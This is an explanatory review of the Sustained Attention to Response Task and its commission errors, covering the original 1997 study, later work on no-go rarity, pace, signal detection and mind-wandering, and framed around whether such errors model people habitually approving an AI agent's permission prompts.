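# Commission errors in the Sustained Attention to Response Task, and how well they model habitual approval clicks

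## What is the Sustained Attention to Response Task, and what did its first experiments show?

The Sustained Attention to Response Task (SART) is a computer test, a little over four minutes long, in which a person presses a key for every digit that appears except one. Healthy adults press for that one digit about four times in 25, although they know the rule and can easily read the digit. Robertson, Manly and colleagues (1997) introduced the task in *'Oops!'* to study lapses of attention in everyday life and after brain injury. A similar lapse may occur with approval prompts, which a program can show before it deletes a file or sends a message so that a person can confirm or refuse the action. Almost all such requests are harmless, and someone who has approved many in a row may approve a harmful one too. That would be a habitual approval click, in which the person confirms the prompt because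 it appeared, without judging the action. Users of Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software, approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Whether a SART error is a fair model of that click depends on what causes the error, which psychologists have disagreed about since the task appeared.

### Pressing as the rule, holding back as the exception

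The SART is a go/no-go task in which the person should press on go trials and hold back on no-go trials. A commission error is a press on a no-go trial, and an omission error is a failure to press on a go trial.

Most go/no-go tasks of this kind make go trials far more common than no-go trials. *Task-irrelevant odours affect both response inhibition and response readiness* explains that this imbalance creates a tendency to respond to whatever comes next. Psychologists call the favoured response prepotent, meaning that frequent use has made it so ready that it happens unless something stops it. In the SART, participants should press for eight of the nine digits, and they make a commission error when the prepotent response leads them to press for the ninth.

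Older tests of sustained attention worked the other way round, in that observers did nothing most of the time and responded only to a rare event. In 1943 the British Air Force wanted to know why its radar operators were missing German submarines, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of their job. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Observers watched a clock hand move in regular steps and had to report the occasional double jump. Over a two-hour watch they detected fewer and fewer of the jumps, with the steepest fall in the first half-hour. This decline, called the vigilance decrement, became the standard subject of vigilance research. Klein and Feltmate (2025) note in *The vigilance decrement* that until the early 1960s researchers defined it simply as a rise in missed targets with time on the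 task.

Robertson and colleagues thought the format was poor at detecting absent-mindedness. Relatives of people with brain injuries often complained that the patient could not concentrate, yet vigilance tests detected the problem only some of the time. Many people also scored near the top, so researchers had to blur the targets or increase the load on the observer's memory to bring performance down. Robertson and colleagues argued that a simple link between a target and a key press soon becomes automatic. The target itself then triggers the correct response, so an observer whose attention has slackened can still score well.

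Their remedy was to attach the automatic habit to the non-targets. Manly, Robertson and colleagues (1999), in *The absent mind*, describe the result as a mindless "stimulus-press, stimulus-press" style, which works well for nearly all of the digits but fails on the target. They explain the difficulty with a model from neuropsychology, the Supervisory Attentional System, in which well-learned routines compete for control of behaviour. The routine most strongly cued by the surroundings tends to win unless a supervisory process intervenes in favour of another. Every go digit in the SART cues the press. Only the target cues the intention to hold back, about once every ten seconds and at the very moment the person needs it. Between targets, only the person's own effort keeps that intention ready.

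The reversal also changes what a lapse looks like. An observer who stops attending during a vigilance test makes fewer responses of any kind, as Klein and Feltmate point out. In the SART, a lapse leads the person to respond when they should have held back. This is the main reason to take the task seriously as a model of careless approval, where the fault is also something the person does. A vigilance test gives a response time only when a target appears, but the SART gives one for nearly every digit, so a researcher can look at how someone was responding in the seconds before an error.

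Commission errors depend heavily on the response rule. In *Perceptual decoupling in the sustained attention to response task is unlikely*, Bedi, Russell and Helton (2024) showed different groups the same digits, each for only 50 milliseconds, under opposite instructions. One group pressed for everything except the 3, as in the SART, and made commission errors on 38 per cent of no-go trials. Another pressed only for the 3 and made commission errors on fewer than 1 per cent. The two percentages measure different mistakes, because a commission error in the second group meant pressing for one of the eight other digits, and that group had no habit of pressing to overcome. But the second group almost never mistook another digit for a 3, so people can evidently tell the digits apart at 50 milliseconds, and hard-to-read digits do not explain the first group's errors.

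### The 1997 procedure

In the original experiment, participants sat about 40 centimetres from a laptop screen and responded with their preferred hand.

1. The participant practised on 18 digits, two of them 3s.
2. The test proper began, and a white digit between 1 and 9 appeared in the centre of a black screen for 250 milliseconds.
3. A mask, a ring with a diagonal cross inside it, replaced the digit for 900 milliseconds. Then the next digit appeared, so that a new one arrived every 1,150 milliseconds.
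4. The participant pressed a key for each digit other than 3 and made no response to a 3.
5. This went on without a break for 225 digits, 25 of each, which took 4.3 minutes. The 3s came in a fixed order that looked random.

The digits appeared in five font sizes, from 12 to 29 millimetres high. Robertson and colleagues varied the size because they wanted people to read the number, and if the 3 had always been the same size, people might have watched for part of its outline instead. They kept the task's other demands low. People had to remember only one digit, did no arithmetic or planning, and could learn the rule from a single sentence.

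The experimenters asked participants to give equal importance to speed and accuracy. Responding faster brings more errors, and *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) traces this trade-off through studies of insects, rodents and primates. The SART favours speed, because a hasty press is an error on only one trial in nine. The timing of the digits does not force participants to hurry, however. Healthy participants typically pressed after about 350 milliseconds, less than a third of the time available before the next digit. One person may therefore make more commission errors than another by paying less attention or by settling on a quicker pace, and researchers cannot tell which from the error count alone.

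### Who made the errors

Robertson and colleagues tested 75 healthy volunteers, aged 18 to 65, and 34 patients with traumatic brain injury. The patients had spent at least 48 hours in Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge and took the test between 9 and 18 months after the injury. Their amnesia after the accident lasted less than an hour in some cases and more than four weeks in 11.

The full groups differed in age, sex and verbal intelligence, so for the main comparison the researchers picked 22 patients and 17 controls who matched on all three. The patients made an average of 7.6 commission errors out of a possible 25 (about 30 per cent of no-go trials), and the controls made 4.0 (about 16 per cent). The difference was statistically reliable, though the spread within each group (standard deviations of 4.8 and 3.2) was wide enough for many patients to have done better than many controls. The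 healthy controls still pressed for roughly one 3 in six, even though they had agreed to try and the test was short.

For comparison, participants also took a more conventional test called Triplets, which had the same pace, length and number of targets. In this test they pressed only when three digits in a row formed an ascending or descending run, such as 5, 6, 7. Patients and controls did not differ significantly on Triplets, though the text and table of the 1997 paper are inconsistent about which group did slightly better. Robertson and colleagues took this as a sign that the SART was the more sensitive measure of attention. They acknowledged that the patients might instead have had trouble stopping a response, which only the SART requires. Triplets also requires people to remember the last two digits, so the tests differ in more than their response rules.

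Patients with more severe injuries tended to make more SART errors. In the 30 patients whose Glasgow Coma Scale scores were available, the correlation between errors and scores was -0.58, with a lower score meaning a deeper coma. SART performance accounted for about a third of the variation in coma scores. Adding the Paced Auditory Serial Addition Test, an established and much more taxing test of mental addition, accounted for only about another 3 per cent.

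The link with everyday life was weaker. Sixty of the volunteers filled in the Cognitive Failures Questionnaire, which asks how often a person makes slips such as throwing away the matchbox and pocketing the used match. For 58 of them, a friend or relative also filled in a version. SART errors correlated with the volunteers' own reports at about .27 in size and with the other people's reports at about .29. Both correlations were significant, but SART errors accounted for only 7 or 8 per cent of the variance in reported everyday slips. Neither age nor estimated intelligence predicted SART errors, and Triplets scores did not correlate with the questionnaires.

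The patients' own reports of lapses, by contrast, were unrelated to their SART errors, while their relatives' reports correlated with the errors at .44. Robertson and colleagues had expected something like this because brain injury can leave people unaware of their own difficulties. However, only 21 patients and relatives had completed the questionnaires. *Measuring sustained attention after traumatic brain injury* also reports a later attempt to reproduce the patient results, with groups of similar size, which found no reliable difference in errors and only small correlations with everyday lapses.

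Scores were fairly stable over time. When 25 healthy volunteers took the test twice, a week apart, their error counts correlated at .76, which is good for so short a test. This stability could reflect either a lasting tendency to drift off or a lasting preference for responding quickly.

### Response times around an error

The finding that most influenced later research came from the presses before and after the no-go digit, 3. Robertson and colleagues averaged the four response times before each 3, then compared the averages for 3s when people pressed with those for 3s when they held back. They also looked at the four trials after an error.

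| | Before a commission error | Before a correct withhold | After a commission error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 328 ms | 377 ms | 363 ms |
| Patients | 345 ms | 381 ms | 349 ms |

Before an error, controls pressed 49 milliseconds faster, roughly an eighth, than before correctly withholding a press. The patients also sped up before errors. After an error, the controls slowed by about 35 milliseconds, but the patients barely changed pace. The patients may have noticed fewer of their errors, or noticed them but adjusted less; response times cannot show which. The patients' response times also varied more from one press to the next, with an average standard deviation of 99 milliseconds, compared with 68 for the controls.

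Neither group made reliably more errors or changed its speed over the 4.3 minutes, so the results did not show the slow decline seen with Mackworth's clock. If attention was failing, it seemed to fail in short spells and then recover.

### Drift into automatic responding, or a weak ability to stop?

Robertson and colleagues explained these findings as a drift from controlled to automatic responding. At first the person looks at each digit and decides whether to press. But the digits arrive on a steady beat and nearly always call for a press, so deciding starts to seem unnecessary and attention wanes. The person begins to press in anticipation of the next digit, barely evaluating it, and response times shorten. When a 3 appears, the person presses anyway. The error then brings attention back, at least in healthy people, and responses slow for a while. Manly and colleagues add that participants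 often said "Oops!" or something similar just after a wrong press, which the researchers took as a sign that people had detected the 3 too late to stop a response already under way.

An obvious alternative explanation was that people who do badly on the task may attend well enough but have trouble stopping a movement once it is ready. Damage to the frontal lobes can impair this ability, called response inhibition, and traumatic brain injury often damages the frontal lobes. Weak response inhibition would therefore explain the patients' extra errors without any problem in attention.

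To weigh the two accounts, the researchers examined which other tests predicted the patients' SART scores. They began with three that they took to involve inhibition: the Stroop test (naming the colour a word is printed in while ignoring what the word says), a card-sorting test, and a test of switching direction while counting. Each explained at most 2 per cent of the variation in SART errors. Adding two tests of sustained attention raised the explained share to between 27 and 32 per cent.

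This favours the attention account, but less strongly than one might think from the numbers. Sorting cards by a new rule is very different from withholding a key press after eight in a row, and a person might be good at sorting but poor at withholding. Robertson and colleagues acknowledged that they had not shown the SART to be closer to tests of sustained attention than to a pure test of response inhibition. They doubted that anyone could devise a pure test, since a lapse of attention would impair performance on that too. They concluded that their evidence as a whole supported the attention account without ruling out the alternative.

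The response times are also ambiguous. People might slow down after an error because their attention has returned, or because they have become more cautious. Two years later, Manly and colleagues described a version of the second explanation that also accounts for the speeding up before errors. Participants are told to be both fast and accurate, but not what pace to aim for. They may find one by trial and error, speeding up until they press for a 3, then slowing down because they take the error as a sign that they were going too fast. Somebody doing this would produce the same pattern of response times while paying close attention throughout. Manly and colleagues still preferred to explain the errors as absent-mindedness.

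One way to choose between these readings is to use thought probes, in which researchers interrupt the task to ask participants where their attention was just beforehand. Robertson and colleagues used none in 1997, so they inferred wandering attention from the speed of key presses. However, probes can alter what they measure. In *The Effects of Anticipating Metacognitive Judgments about Mind-Wandering*, Safati and Smilek (2026) note from earlier work that people report less mind-wandering when probes come closer together. In their own experiments, people who could see a probe coming also reported less mind-wandering.

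Researchers still describe the task both ways. *Effects of A Brief Resonance Frequency Breathing Exercise on Heart Rate Variability*, a study of people with generalised anxiety, uses the 1997 procedure with the same digits and timings, and lists it as a measure of response inhibition.

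## How do rarer no-go trials and a faster pace change the errors?

In the original SART, one trial in nine was a no-go trial and a digit appeared every 1.15 seconds. Later experimenters varied both and found that people press wrongly more often when no-go trials are rarer, with the increase steepening as go trials approach 100 per cent. A faster pace also seems to increase these errors, though there is less evidence for this. Approval prompts differ from the SART because harmful prompts are probably much rarer than one in nine, and prompts do not arrive every second.

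### Making the no-go digit more common

Manly and colleagues first compared the standard SART with an easier version that differed in two ways: half the digits were no-go digits, and a rest followed every ten trials. From 60 volunteers, they chose the 15 who reported the most everyday slips and the 15 who reported the fewest, and everyone did both tasks. Out of 25 scored no-go trials, the group with more reported slips averaged 8.3 errors on the standard task and 2.0 on the easier one. The other group averaged 4.6 and 1.7.

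Either change could have helped, so two further experiments separated their effects. Fourteen of the same people came back almost two years later and did blocks of equal length with three different shares of no-go trials. Fifteen new participants did a similar experiment, with a rest after every 45 trials. The table gives commission errors as a percentage of the scored no-go trials.

| | 11% no-go trials | 22% or 25% no-go trials | 50% no-go trials |
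|---|---|---|---|
| Absent-minded group (7 people) | 31% | 28% | 1% |
| Less absent-minded group (7 people) | 12% | 7% | 3% |
| Newcomers (15 people) | 33% | 26% | 13% |

Doubling the share of no-go trials from 11 to 22 per cent helped the newcomers only a little, and the difference could have been due to chance. Most of the improvement came when no-go trials made up half the total. People also pressed more slowly as no-go trials became more common. The absent-minded group, for instance, slowed from 356 to 404 milliseconds.

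The length of an unbroken run mattered much less. The newcomers made 19.0 errors on 50 no-go trials when they did 225 trials without a rest and 16.7 when they rested after every 45, a difference that was also not significant.

Manly and colleagues concluded that the task strains attention over seconds rather than minutes. When half the trials are no-go trials, a 3 appears every two or three seconds instead of every ten, and each one renews the intention to hold back. But when 3s are rarer, people also have less reason to wait before pressing, so even someone paying full attention would speed up and make more errors.

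The two groups of seven did not differ reliably in speed, even though one made more than twice as many errors as the other when the 3 was rare. This is some evidence against that second reading, but the absent-minded group was about 23 milliseconds faster in that condition, and the experiment had too few people to show whether that difference was real.

### Approaching a go trial every time

In contrast, Wilson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2016) included even rarer no-go trials in *Go-stimuli proportion influences response strategy in a sustained attention to response task*. Thirty students each did four versions of the task, in random order, with go trials making up 50, 65, 80 or 95 per cent of the total. The timing matched the SART, but pictures of two military robots replaced the digits. Before each version, the experimenters told participants the proportion of go trials. The researchers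 excluded two students who made too many errors of both kinds.

Errors rose faster than linearly as the share of go trials increased. At 95 per cent, the remaining 28 people pressed on about 70 per cent of no-go trials, though each person met only about ten such trials in that version, so individual scores were rough. Response times fell in a similar curve, with what looked like the largest drop between 65 and 80 per cent. Wilson and colleagues suggested that there might be a threshold in that range beyond which the prepared press becomes much harder to stop. The idea came from an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, using a simulated firearm. Participants shot at friends no more often when half the figures were foes than when 11 per cent were, but much more often when 89 per cent were.

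People made more errors in the versions where they pressed faster. To measure this trade-off within each person, the researchers put each participant's four error rates and four average response times on a common scale, which removed differences between people, and then pooled them. Response times and error rates had a very strong correlation of -.92. That is less surprising given that the go share affected both speed and errors. Correlations across people doing the same version avoid this problem, and they were still substantial, from -.48 at a 50 per cent go share to -.76 at 80 per cent.

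Participants also filled in a questionnaire about their thoughts after each version. As the go share rose, thoughts unrelated to the task became, if anything, slightly rarer. They should have become more frequent if long runs of pressing make people's minds wander. Thoughts about the task became more frequent, which Wilson and colleagues took as a sign that people stayed engaged and were choosing a faster way of responding.

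The questionnaire asks about four minutes as a whole, so attention could lapse for a few seconds before each error without much effect on the answers. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that errors may also have caused the thoughts. A person who keeps pressing for the wrong robot has reason to think about the task. When individuals are compared, though, those who reported more thoughts about the task in general made fewer errors.

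Four go shares are too few to tell a threshold from a smooth curve. Bedi (2018), in *Perceptual or Motor Decoupling*, a doctoral thesis, reports a much larger experiment that used ten. The 406 participants each did one version only, with the usual digits and timing and a go share of 50, 64, 74, 78, 82, 86, 90, 94, 98 or 100 per cent. The average error rates of the nine groups that had any no-go trials lay very close to this curve, where *g* is the go share as a proportion:

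error rate = 0.0492 × e^(2.659*g*)

On the fitted curve, the error rate on no-go trials rises from about 19 per cent when half the trials are go trials to 67 per cent when 98 per cent are. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the go share multiplies the error rate by about 1.3, which adds about six percentage points near the bottom of the range and about 16 near the top. The curve steepens throughout without a jump, so the data give no particular reason to believe there is a threshold. A power function fitted the data about equally well. It would be unwise to use either curve to predict the error rate when only one trial in a thousand is a no-go trial.

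The error rate when go and no-go trials are equally common is less certain than how errors change as no-go trials become rarer. With equal numbers of each, the students in Bedi's study made several times as many errors as the 14 returning volunteers in Manly and colleagues' study, and it is unclear why.

Bedi also found that correct presses sped up from roughly 435 milliseconds when 50 per cent of trials were go trials to 305 milliseconds when 98 per cent were. Mistaken presses were about 50 milliseconds faster than correct ones, and they sped up too. Their speeding up is hard to reconcile with the model in which people choose on each trial between pressing at once and checking first, because pressing at once should take the same time whatever the share of go trials.

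Omission errors stayed at around 1 per cent for every go share from 64 to 98 per cent. Bedi argues that if repeated pressing made people disengage from the task, they would have missed more go trials as the go share rose. The steady rate counts against the idea that people stop responding to the screen altogether. It counts less against the drift that Robertson and colleagues described, because someone who presses automatically for every digit will not miss any go trials.

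When pressing is the rare response, people make fewer commission errors but miss more go trials. In *The Passive Strategy During a Sustained Attention to Responses Task (SART)*, Ray and Witchel (2026) tested 103 people online with several shares of go trials, and found that participants tended to do whatever the task usually required. When only 4 per cent of trials called for a press, they made the fewest commission errors, but responded most slowly and missed the most go trials. They also rated this version the most passive.

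### How fast is fast enough?

A high share of go trials may not be enough to make a response prepotent. Wessel (2018), in *Prepotent motor activity and inhibitory control demands in different variants*, used scalp electrodes to look directly for a prepared press on no-go trials where people successfully held back. Before a hand movement, electrical activity builds up more strongly over the side of the brain that controls that hand. This difference is called the lateralised readiness potential, and any sign of it on those trials means that the person began to prepare a press but did not make it.

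Wessel had participants do four go/no-go tasks that differed in how rare the no-go trials were and how long each trial lasted. Only fast tasks with rare no-go trials reliably produced the signal. Wessel also used a task in which a cue to stop follows the cue to respond, to identify brain activity associated with stopping a movement. That activity was 75 per cent weaker in slow tasks with equal numbers of go and no-go trials than in fast tasks with rare no-go trials.

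By Wessel's count, about 40 per cent of published go/no-go studies used equal numbers of go and no-go trials, and about 20 per cent left more than four seconds between stimuli. Many of those tasks may demand little stopping, even though their designs look much like the SART's. Wessel compared only four tasks, however, so the results do not show exactly how rare no-go trials must be, or how fast the pace must be, for a task to demand stopping.

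Direct evidence that a slower pace reduces errors is limited. *Task-irrelevant odours affect both response inhibition and response readiness* summarises earlier work in which people found it harder to withhold a response when stimuli came less than four seconds apart. In *Rate-Associated Differences in Within-Session Motor-Inhibitory Performance* (2026), physically active volunteers moved an elbow in response to stimuli that came at 40, 50, 60 or 70 a minute. They made fewer errors at 40 a minute, but each rate had its own fixed sequence of go and no-go trials, and the sequence for the slowest rate may just have been easier.

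If a slower pace does reduce errors, that is a problem for Manly and colleagues' explanation. Slowing the task without changing the share of no-go trials makes people wait longer for each no-go trial. If errors depended only on how many seconds a person had to keep an intention in mind, a slower task should produce more of them. But a slower task also gives people more time to read each stimulus and disrupts the rhythm of pressing, and these effects could outweigh the longer wait.

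### Is pressing too readily a mistake?

Commission errors may reflect failures of attention or of stopping, but people may also press readily because pressing is usually right. Signal detection theory allows for this possibility by separating how ready someone is to press from how well they tell the stimuli apart. An error count mixes the two together.

In the simplest version, every stimulus gives the person some evidence that a press is due. Go stimuli give more on average than no-go stimuli, but the amounts vary from trial to trial and the two ranges overlap. The person presses whenever the evidence passes a level called the criterion. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025) explains that people can move their criterion to suit the rewards and penalties of the possible outcomes. Lowering it leads to more correct and incorrect presses.

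Bedi and colleagues applied this to the SART by treating a press on a go trial as a hit and a press on a no-go trial as a false alarm. If *H* is the proportion of go trials on which the person presses, and *F* the proportion of no-go trials, the two measures are:

d' = z(*H*) - z(*F*)

c = -[z(*H*) + z(*F*)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion to a position on the standard bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. The measure d' is the distance between the average evidence from go and no-go stimuli, and it is larger when the person tells them apart better. The response bias, c, is zero when the criterion lies midway between the two averages and negative when the person leans towards pressing.

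Suppose a group presses on 98.9 per cent of go trials and 44.8 per cent of no-go trials, which would not be unusual for the SART. Then z(*H*) is 2.29 and z(*F*) is -0.13. That gives a d' of about 2.42 and a c of about -1.08, which is a strong bias towards pressing.

If a wrong press and a missed press are equally bad, the criterion (c) that minimises errors is the natural logarithm of the ratio of no-go to go trials, divided by d'. The SART has eight go trials for each no-go trial, so the best c is ln(1/8)/2.42, or about -0.86. The base rate therefore justifies most of the group's readiness to press. The table shows how many errors a person with the same d' would make, on average, in a standard run of 225 trials.

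| Criterion | Wrong presses (out of 25) | Missed presses (out of 200) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lean (c = 0) | 2.8 | 22.6 | 25.4 |
| Best for the base rate (c = -0.86) | 9.1 | 3.9 | 12.9 |
| The group in the example (c = -1.08) | 11.2 | 2.2 | 13.4 |

Even with the best criterion, a person would press for about nine of the 25 no-go digits. Someone who dropped their bias toward pressing to avoid most of those errors would fail to press for more than 20 go digits and make almost twice as many errors overall. The group in the example is too biased toward pressing, but this adds only about half an error per run.

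The calculation assumes that both errors are equally bad. If a wrong press were eight times as bad as a missed one, the best c would be zero, and if it were worse than that, the person should lean towards holding back. Letting an agent delete the wrong files may be far worse than refusing a harmless request, so a criterion that suits the SART could be much too lenient for approval prompts.

Bedi and colleagues favour response bias as the main explanation of SART errors, and describe people as becoming "trigger happy" when nearly every stimulus calls for a response. This fits the basic pattern well, because as go trials become more common, the best criterion shifts towards pressing, so people should press faster, make more commission errors and miss few go trials. *Manipulating perceptual parameters in a continuous performance task* (2017) reports a similar shift in another attention test,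 where changing to a go/no-go format mainly altered response bias. But the explanation is contested, and Shelat and Giesbrecht (2025) argue in *Perceptual decoupling in the sustained attention to response task is likely* that failures to process the digits probably contribute.

In Bedi and colleagues' own comparison of the SART with the reversed rule, the average d' was 2.70 for the SART and above 4 when people pressed only for the 3. A change in bias alone doesn't explain this difference, because it should leave d' the same. Haste might explain it, since people who press before they finish reading a digit will tell the digits apart less well. But when the researchers made people wait before pressing, c changed and d' stayed about the same.

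The drop in d' affects how much of the error rate can be justified by the base rate. With a d' of 4, a person who used the best criterion for the SART would press on only about 7 per cent of no-go trials, compared with 36 per cent in the worked example. People's readiness to press may be appropriate for how well they tell the digits apart during the task, but they seem able to tell them apart much better.

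### One criterion for the whole run

Researchers usually calculate c from all of a person's trials together, which hides any change from moment to moment. A person might wrongly press for 5 per cent of the 3s while concentrating and 85 per cent while pressing on autopilot. If they spent half the run in each state, their overall error rate would be 45 per cent, almost exactly that of the group in the example. Someone with a steady, moderate lean towards pressing could have the same error rate without any lapses, and researchers could not tell the two people apart from *H* and *F* for the whole run. Switching between criteria also lowers the d' calculated from the totals, so it might explain part of the puzzling drop.

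Response times could help to distinguish these two people, but the basic theory makes little use of them. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) note in *Beyond detection rate* that signal detection theory gives no clear way to interpret response times, although fluctuations in speed are among the most useful measures from tasks like the SART. Robertson and colleagues found that people speed up before errors, which suggests that readiness to press changes during the run. The base rate cannot explain that change, because it stays the same throughout. Bedi and colleagues call for longer versions of the task to find out how the criterion changes over time.

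## What happens just before an error, and is the mind wandering?

People doing the SART tend to press faster and less evenly in the seconds before a commission error. They also make more errors shortly before reporting that their minds had wandered. But mind-wandering does not necessarily cause the errors. An easy rhythm might allow both the wandering and the errors, or people might notice a mistake and conclude that they had not been paying attention.

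### Uneven, early and missing presses

Robertson and colleagues compared average response times before errors, but an average doesn't show how much the times varied. Someone who alternates between 250 and 450 milliseconds has the same average as someone who presses at 350 every time. Researchers therefore also use the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of a person's response times divided by their mean. It would be about 0.29 for the person who alternates and zero for the steady one.

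Researchers usually take uneven pressing as a sign that attention comes and goes. Steady pressing is harder to interpret, as *Modulating mind-wandering in dysphoria* explains, because a person may press steadily either while examining every digit or while ignoring the digits and pressing in time with them. Response times should vary most in someone who alternates between careful and absent-minded pressing.

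Some presses come too early to be reactions to the digit. Hawkins, Mittner and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling distracted performance*, gave 19 psychology students 720 trials of the SART, with a new digit every 1.4 seconds. Every student made at least some presses within 150 milliseconds of the digit appearing, which is generally too soon to have decided what it is. These presses were only occasional for some students but made up a substantial share of the total for others. For almost all the students, a fast press was about as likely on a no-go trial as on a go trial, as expected if the digit did not influence the press.

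A missed go trial suggests a different problem from pressing on autopilot. In 2009, Cheyne and colleagues combined uneven, early and missing presses in a model with three states of disengagement from the task:

- In *occurrent task inattention*, attention to the individual digits comes and goes, and response times become uneven.
- In *generic task inattention*, the person keeps up the routine with little regard for what is on the screen, and starts to press too early.
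- In *response disengagement*, even the routine breaks down, and the person misses go trials.

Cheyne and colleagues applied the model to the SART by examining the order in which these signs and commission errors occurred. They concluded that inattention leads to errors and that errors also lead to inattention. For instance, a person who has just pressed for a 3 may start thinking about the mistake and pay less attention to the next digits. Robertson and colleagues had proposed almost the opposite, that an error brings attention back to the task.

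The order of events cannot settle this. If a lapse lasts ten seconds and an error happens in the middle of it, the person will show signs of inattention after the error even if the error did not cause them. Both proposals may also be right about different people, or about the same person at different moments. Someone can slow down to avoid another mistake while still preoccupied with the last one.

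### Pictures that fade into each other

The digits in the SART appear suddenly, and each one may prompt a press or briefly recapture wandering attention. In 2013, Esterman and colleagues removed these sudden onsets with the gradual-onset continuous performance task, in which each picture fades into the next at a constant rate. Participants press for the common kind of picture and hold back for the rare kind. *Predicting attentional lapses using response time speed in continuous performance tasks* (Shelat, Schooler and Giesbrecht, 2024) describes how researchers use response times from such tasks to divide a session into steady periods, when a person is "in the zone", and erratic ones.

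Esterman and colleagues found that people made fewer errors during the steady periods. Steadiness was therefore mostly a good sign in their task, not a sign of mindless pressing. The SART may be different, because its digits appear suddenly on a regular beat, which makes it easier to press along without looking.

During the steady periods, their brain scans showed more activity in the default mode network, a group of brain regions that tends to be active when thoughts turn inward. Errors became more likely only when this activity rose beyond a moderate level. Activity in the network does not directly measure mind-wandering, but the result suggests that people can do the task well while having some inward thoughts.

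### Brain activity before a lapse

Attention may start to fade well before an error. In 2009, O'Connell and colleagues reported changes in alpha waves up to 20 seconds before a mistake. Alpha waves are a brain rhythm of about ten cycles per second that tends to strengthen when people turn their attention away from what they see. However, the study didn't use the SART. People watched a series of patterns and responded only when one stayed on the screen longer than usual, so their mistakes were missed targets. The changes may be different before a press that someone should have withheld.

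Andrillon and colleagues used two versions of the SART, one with digits and one with faces. In 2021 they reported that slow waves, like those seen as a person falls asleep, appeared briefly in parts of participants' brains while they were awake and doing the task. The waves accompanied lapses in performance and preceded reports that the mind had wandered or gone blank. Their location differed depending on whether the person was responding impulsively or sluggishly. If these waves cause the lapses, a tired person could make an error without having been thinking about anything else.

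Alpha waves also strengthen before people report mind-wandering in the SART. In *Effects of task context on EEG correlates of mind-wandering*, Compton, Shudrenko and colleagues (2023) found that 37 students' alpha power was about 60 per cent higher in the five seconds before they answered a thought probe by reporting mind-wandering than before they reported being on task. The increase was similar in the SART and in a harder task, a six-colour Stroop test.

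But alpha waves are a poor predictor of whether someone's mind is wandering at any single moment. Jin, Borst and van Vugt (2019), in *Predicting task-general mind-wandering with EEG*, trained a program to tell from brain recordings which trials came before a report of mind-wandering. In a slow version of the SART, it was right 64 per cent of the time on average, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Using only alpha power from a single well-chosen electrode worked about as well as using all 25 measures.

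Both of these experiments connect brain activity with what people reported, and only indirectly with their errors. According to Shelat and colleagues' summary, *Going AWOL in the brain* (2008) found that the brain's response to a stimulus was smaller both during errors and before reports of off-task thought. This suggests that the errors and the reports may come from the same state, although two different causes could weaken the response in the same way.

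### What people report when interrupted

Hawkins and colleagues interrupted their students 20 times, with 30 to 45 trials between interruptions, and asked where their attention had been during the previous trial. The students answered on a four-point scale from "on-task" to "off-task". The researchers then estimated the group's typical performance in the trials before each answer, using every window length from three to ten trials.

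In the three trials before a fully off-task report, students pressed about 85 milliseconds faster (plausible range 38 to 133) than before a fully on-task report. Their response times were also more variable. The estimated commission error rate was 89 per cent before off-task reports and 24 per cent before on-task reports. Omission errors increased very slightly.

The difference in error rates is large, but it is based on little data from each student. Only one trial in nine was a no-go trial, so a window of ten trials contained about one and most windows of three contained none. Even with windows of ten, each student had only about 22 no-go trials, spread over four possible answers. The statistical method accounts for the uneven numbers by estimating a group average, but the 89 per cent figure could easily be far from the true value. The difference in speed is more trustworthy because almost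 every trial provides a response time.

There is little doubt that people make more errors before off-task reports. Hawkins and colleagues cite a series of earlier experiments with the same result, including two by McVay and Kane, published in 2009 and 2012. But the size of the increase seems to depend a good deal on the task and on how researchers count errors.

Jin and colleagues found a much smaller difference with their slow version, in which a word appeared about every six seconds. Participants pressed for words in lower case and held back for the 11 per cent in capitals. In the six trials before each probe, the 18 people analysed responded correctly 93 per cent of the time when they then reported mind-wandering and 95 per cent when they reported thinking about the task. They were also 18 milliseconds faster before reports of mind-wandering. Neither difference was statistically significant,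 though both came close. Most of the trials were go trials, which people rarely miss, so the difference in accuracy on no-go trials could be larger than two percentage points.

### Speed and mind-wandering come apart

If people speed up because their minds have wandered, fast presses should predict off-task reports as reliably as they predict errors. Shelat and colleagues reviewed tests of this prediction and found mixed results.

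Smallwood and colleagues tested 22 students in a 2008 study. Steadily shortening response times seemed to predict both errors and "zone outs", episodes of mind-wandering that people do not notice until asked. In 2012, McVay and Kane analysed SART data from 386 people. Speeding up again predicted errors, but it did not consistently predict off-task thoughts. People were more likely to say they were on task after unusually slow presses.

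McVay and Kane did not ask whether people were aware that their minds had wandered, so they might have missed an effect limited to zone outs. Polychroni and colleagues did ask, in 2020, and still found no pattern of response times that predicted whether attention was on the task. A swing from fast to slow to fast did predict less awareness of off-task thoughts, but this pattern differs from the one in 2008.

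Henríquez and colleagues, however, found in 2016 that a sudden, extreme slowing of responses predicted off-task reports. In their study, a computer detected unusual response times during the SART and presented a thought probe immediately afterwards. This result does not directly contradict Hawkins and colleagues, who averaged response times over at least three trials, so one slow press among several fast ones would barely have changed their average.

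Inattention could either speed up or slow down responses. A person who stops checking the digits will press sooner, while a person absorbed in a memory may be late to notice a new digit. A mixture of the two would leave the average response time almost unchanged but make response times more variable. That would explain why variability has been a more consistent sign of mind-wandering than average speed.

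Fast pressing seems to go with taking in less of what is on the screen. DeBettencourt and colleagues showed this in 2019 without asking people about their thoughts. People saw coloured shapes and pressed one key for the common shape and another for the rare one. When someone's last three presses were much faster or slower than usual for that person, the computer tested them without warning on the colours they had just seen. People did worse after fast presses than after slow ones, even when the researchers took errors on the main task into account. In an earlier experiment, people were also less likely to recognise photographs that had followed a run of fast presses.

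Both results could come from mind wandering, or from people deciding to go faster and looking less closely as a result. The memory tests measure how much people took in, but not what they were thinking about.

### Do people who wander more make more errors?

People who report more mind-wandering make more errors, but the relationship is modest. Compton and colleagues tested 59 students and combined several self-reports from the SART and the Stroop test into one score for general mind-wandering. This score correlated at -.36 with accuracy on the SART's no-go trials, so it accounted for about 13 per cent of the variance in accuracy. A separate score for how much of the wandering was deliberate did not predict accuracy.

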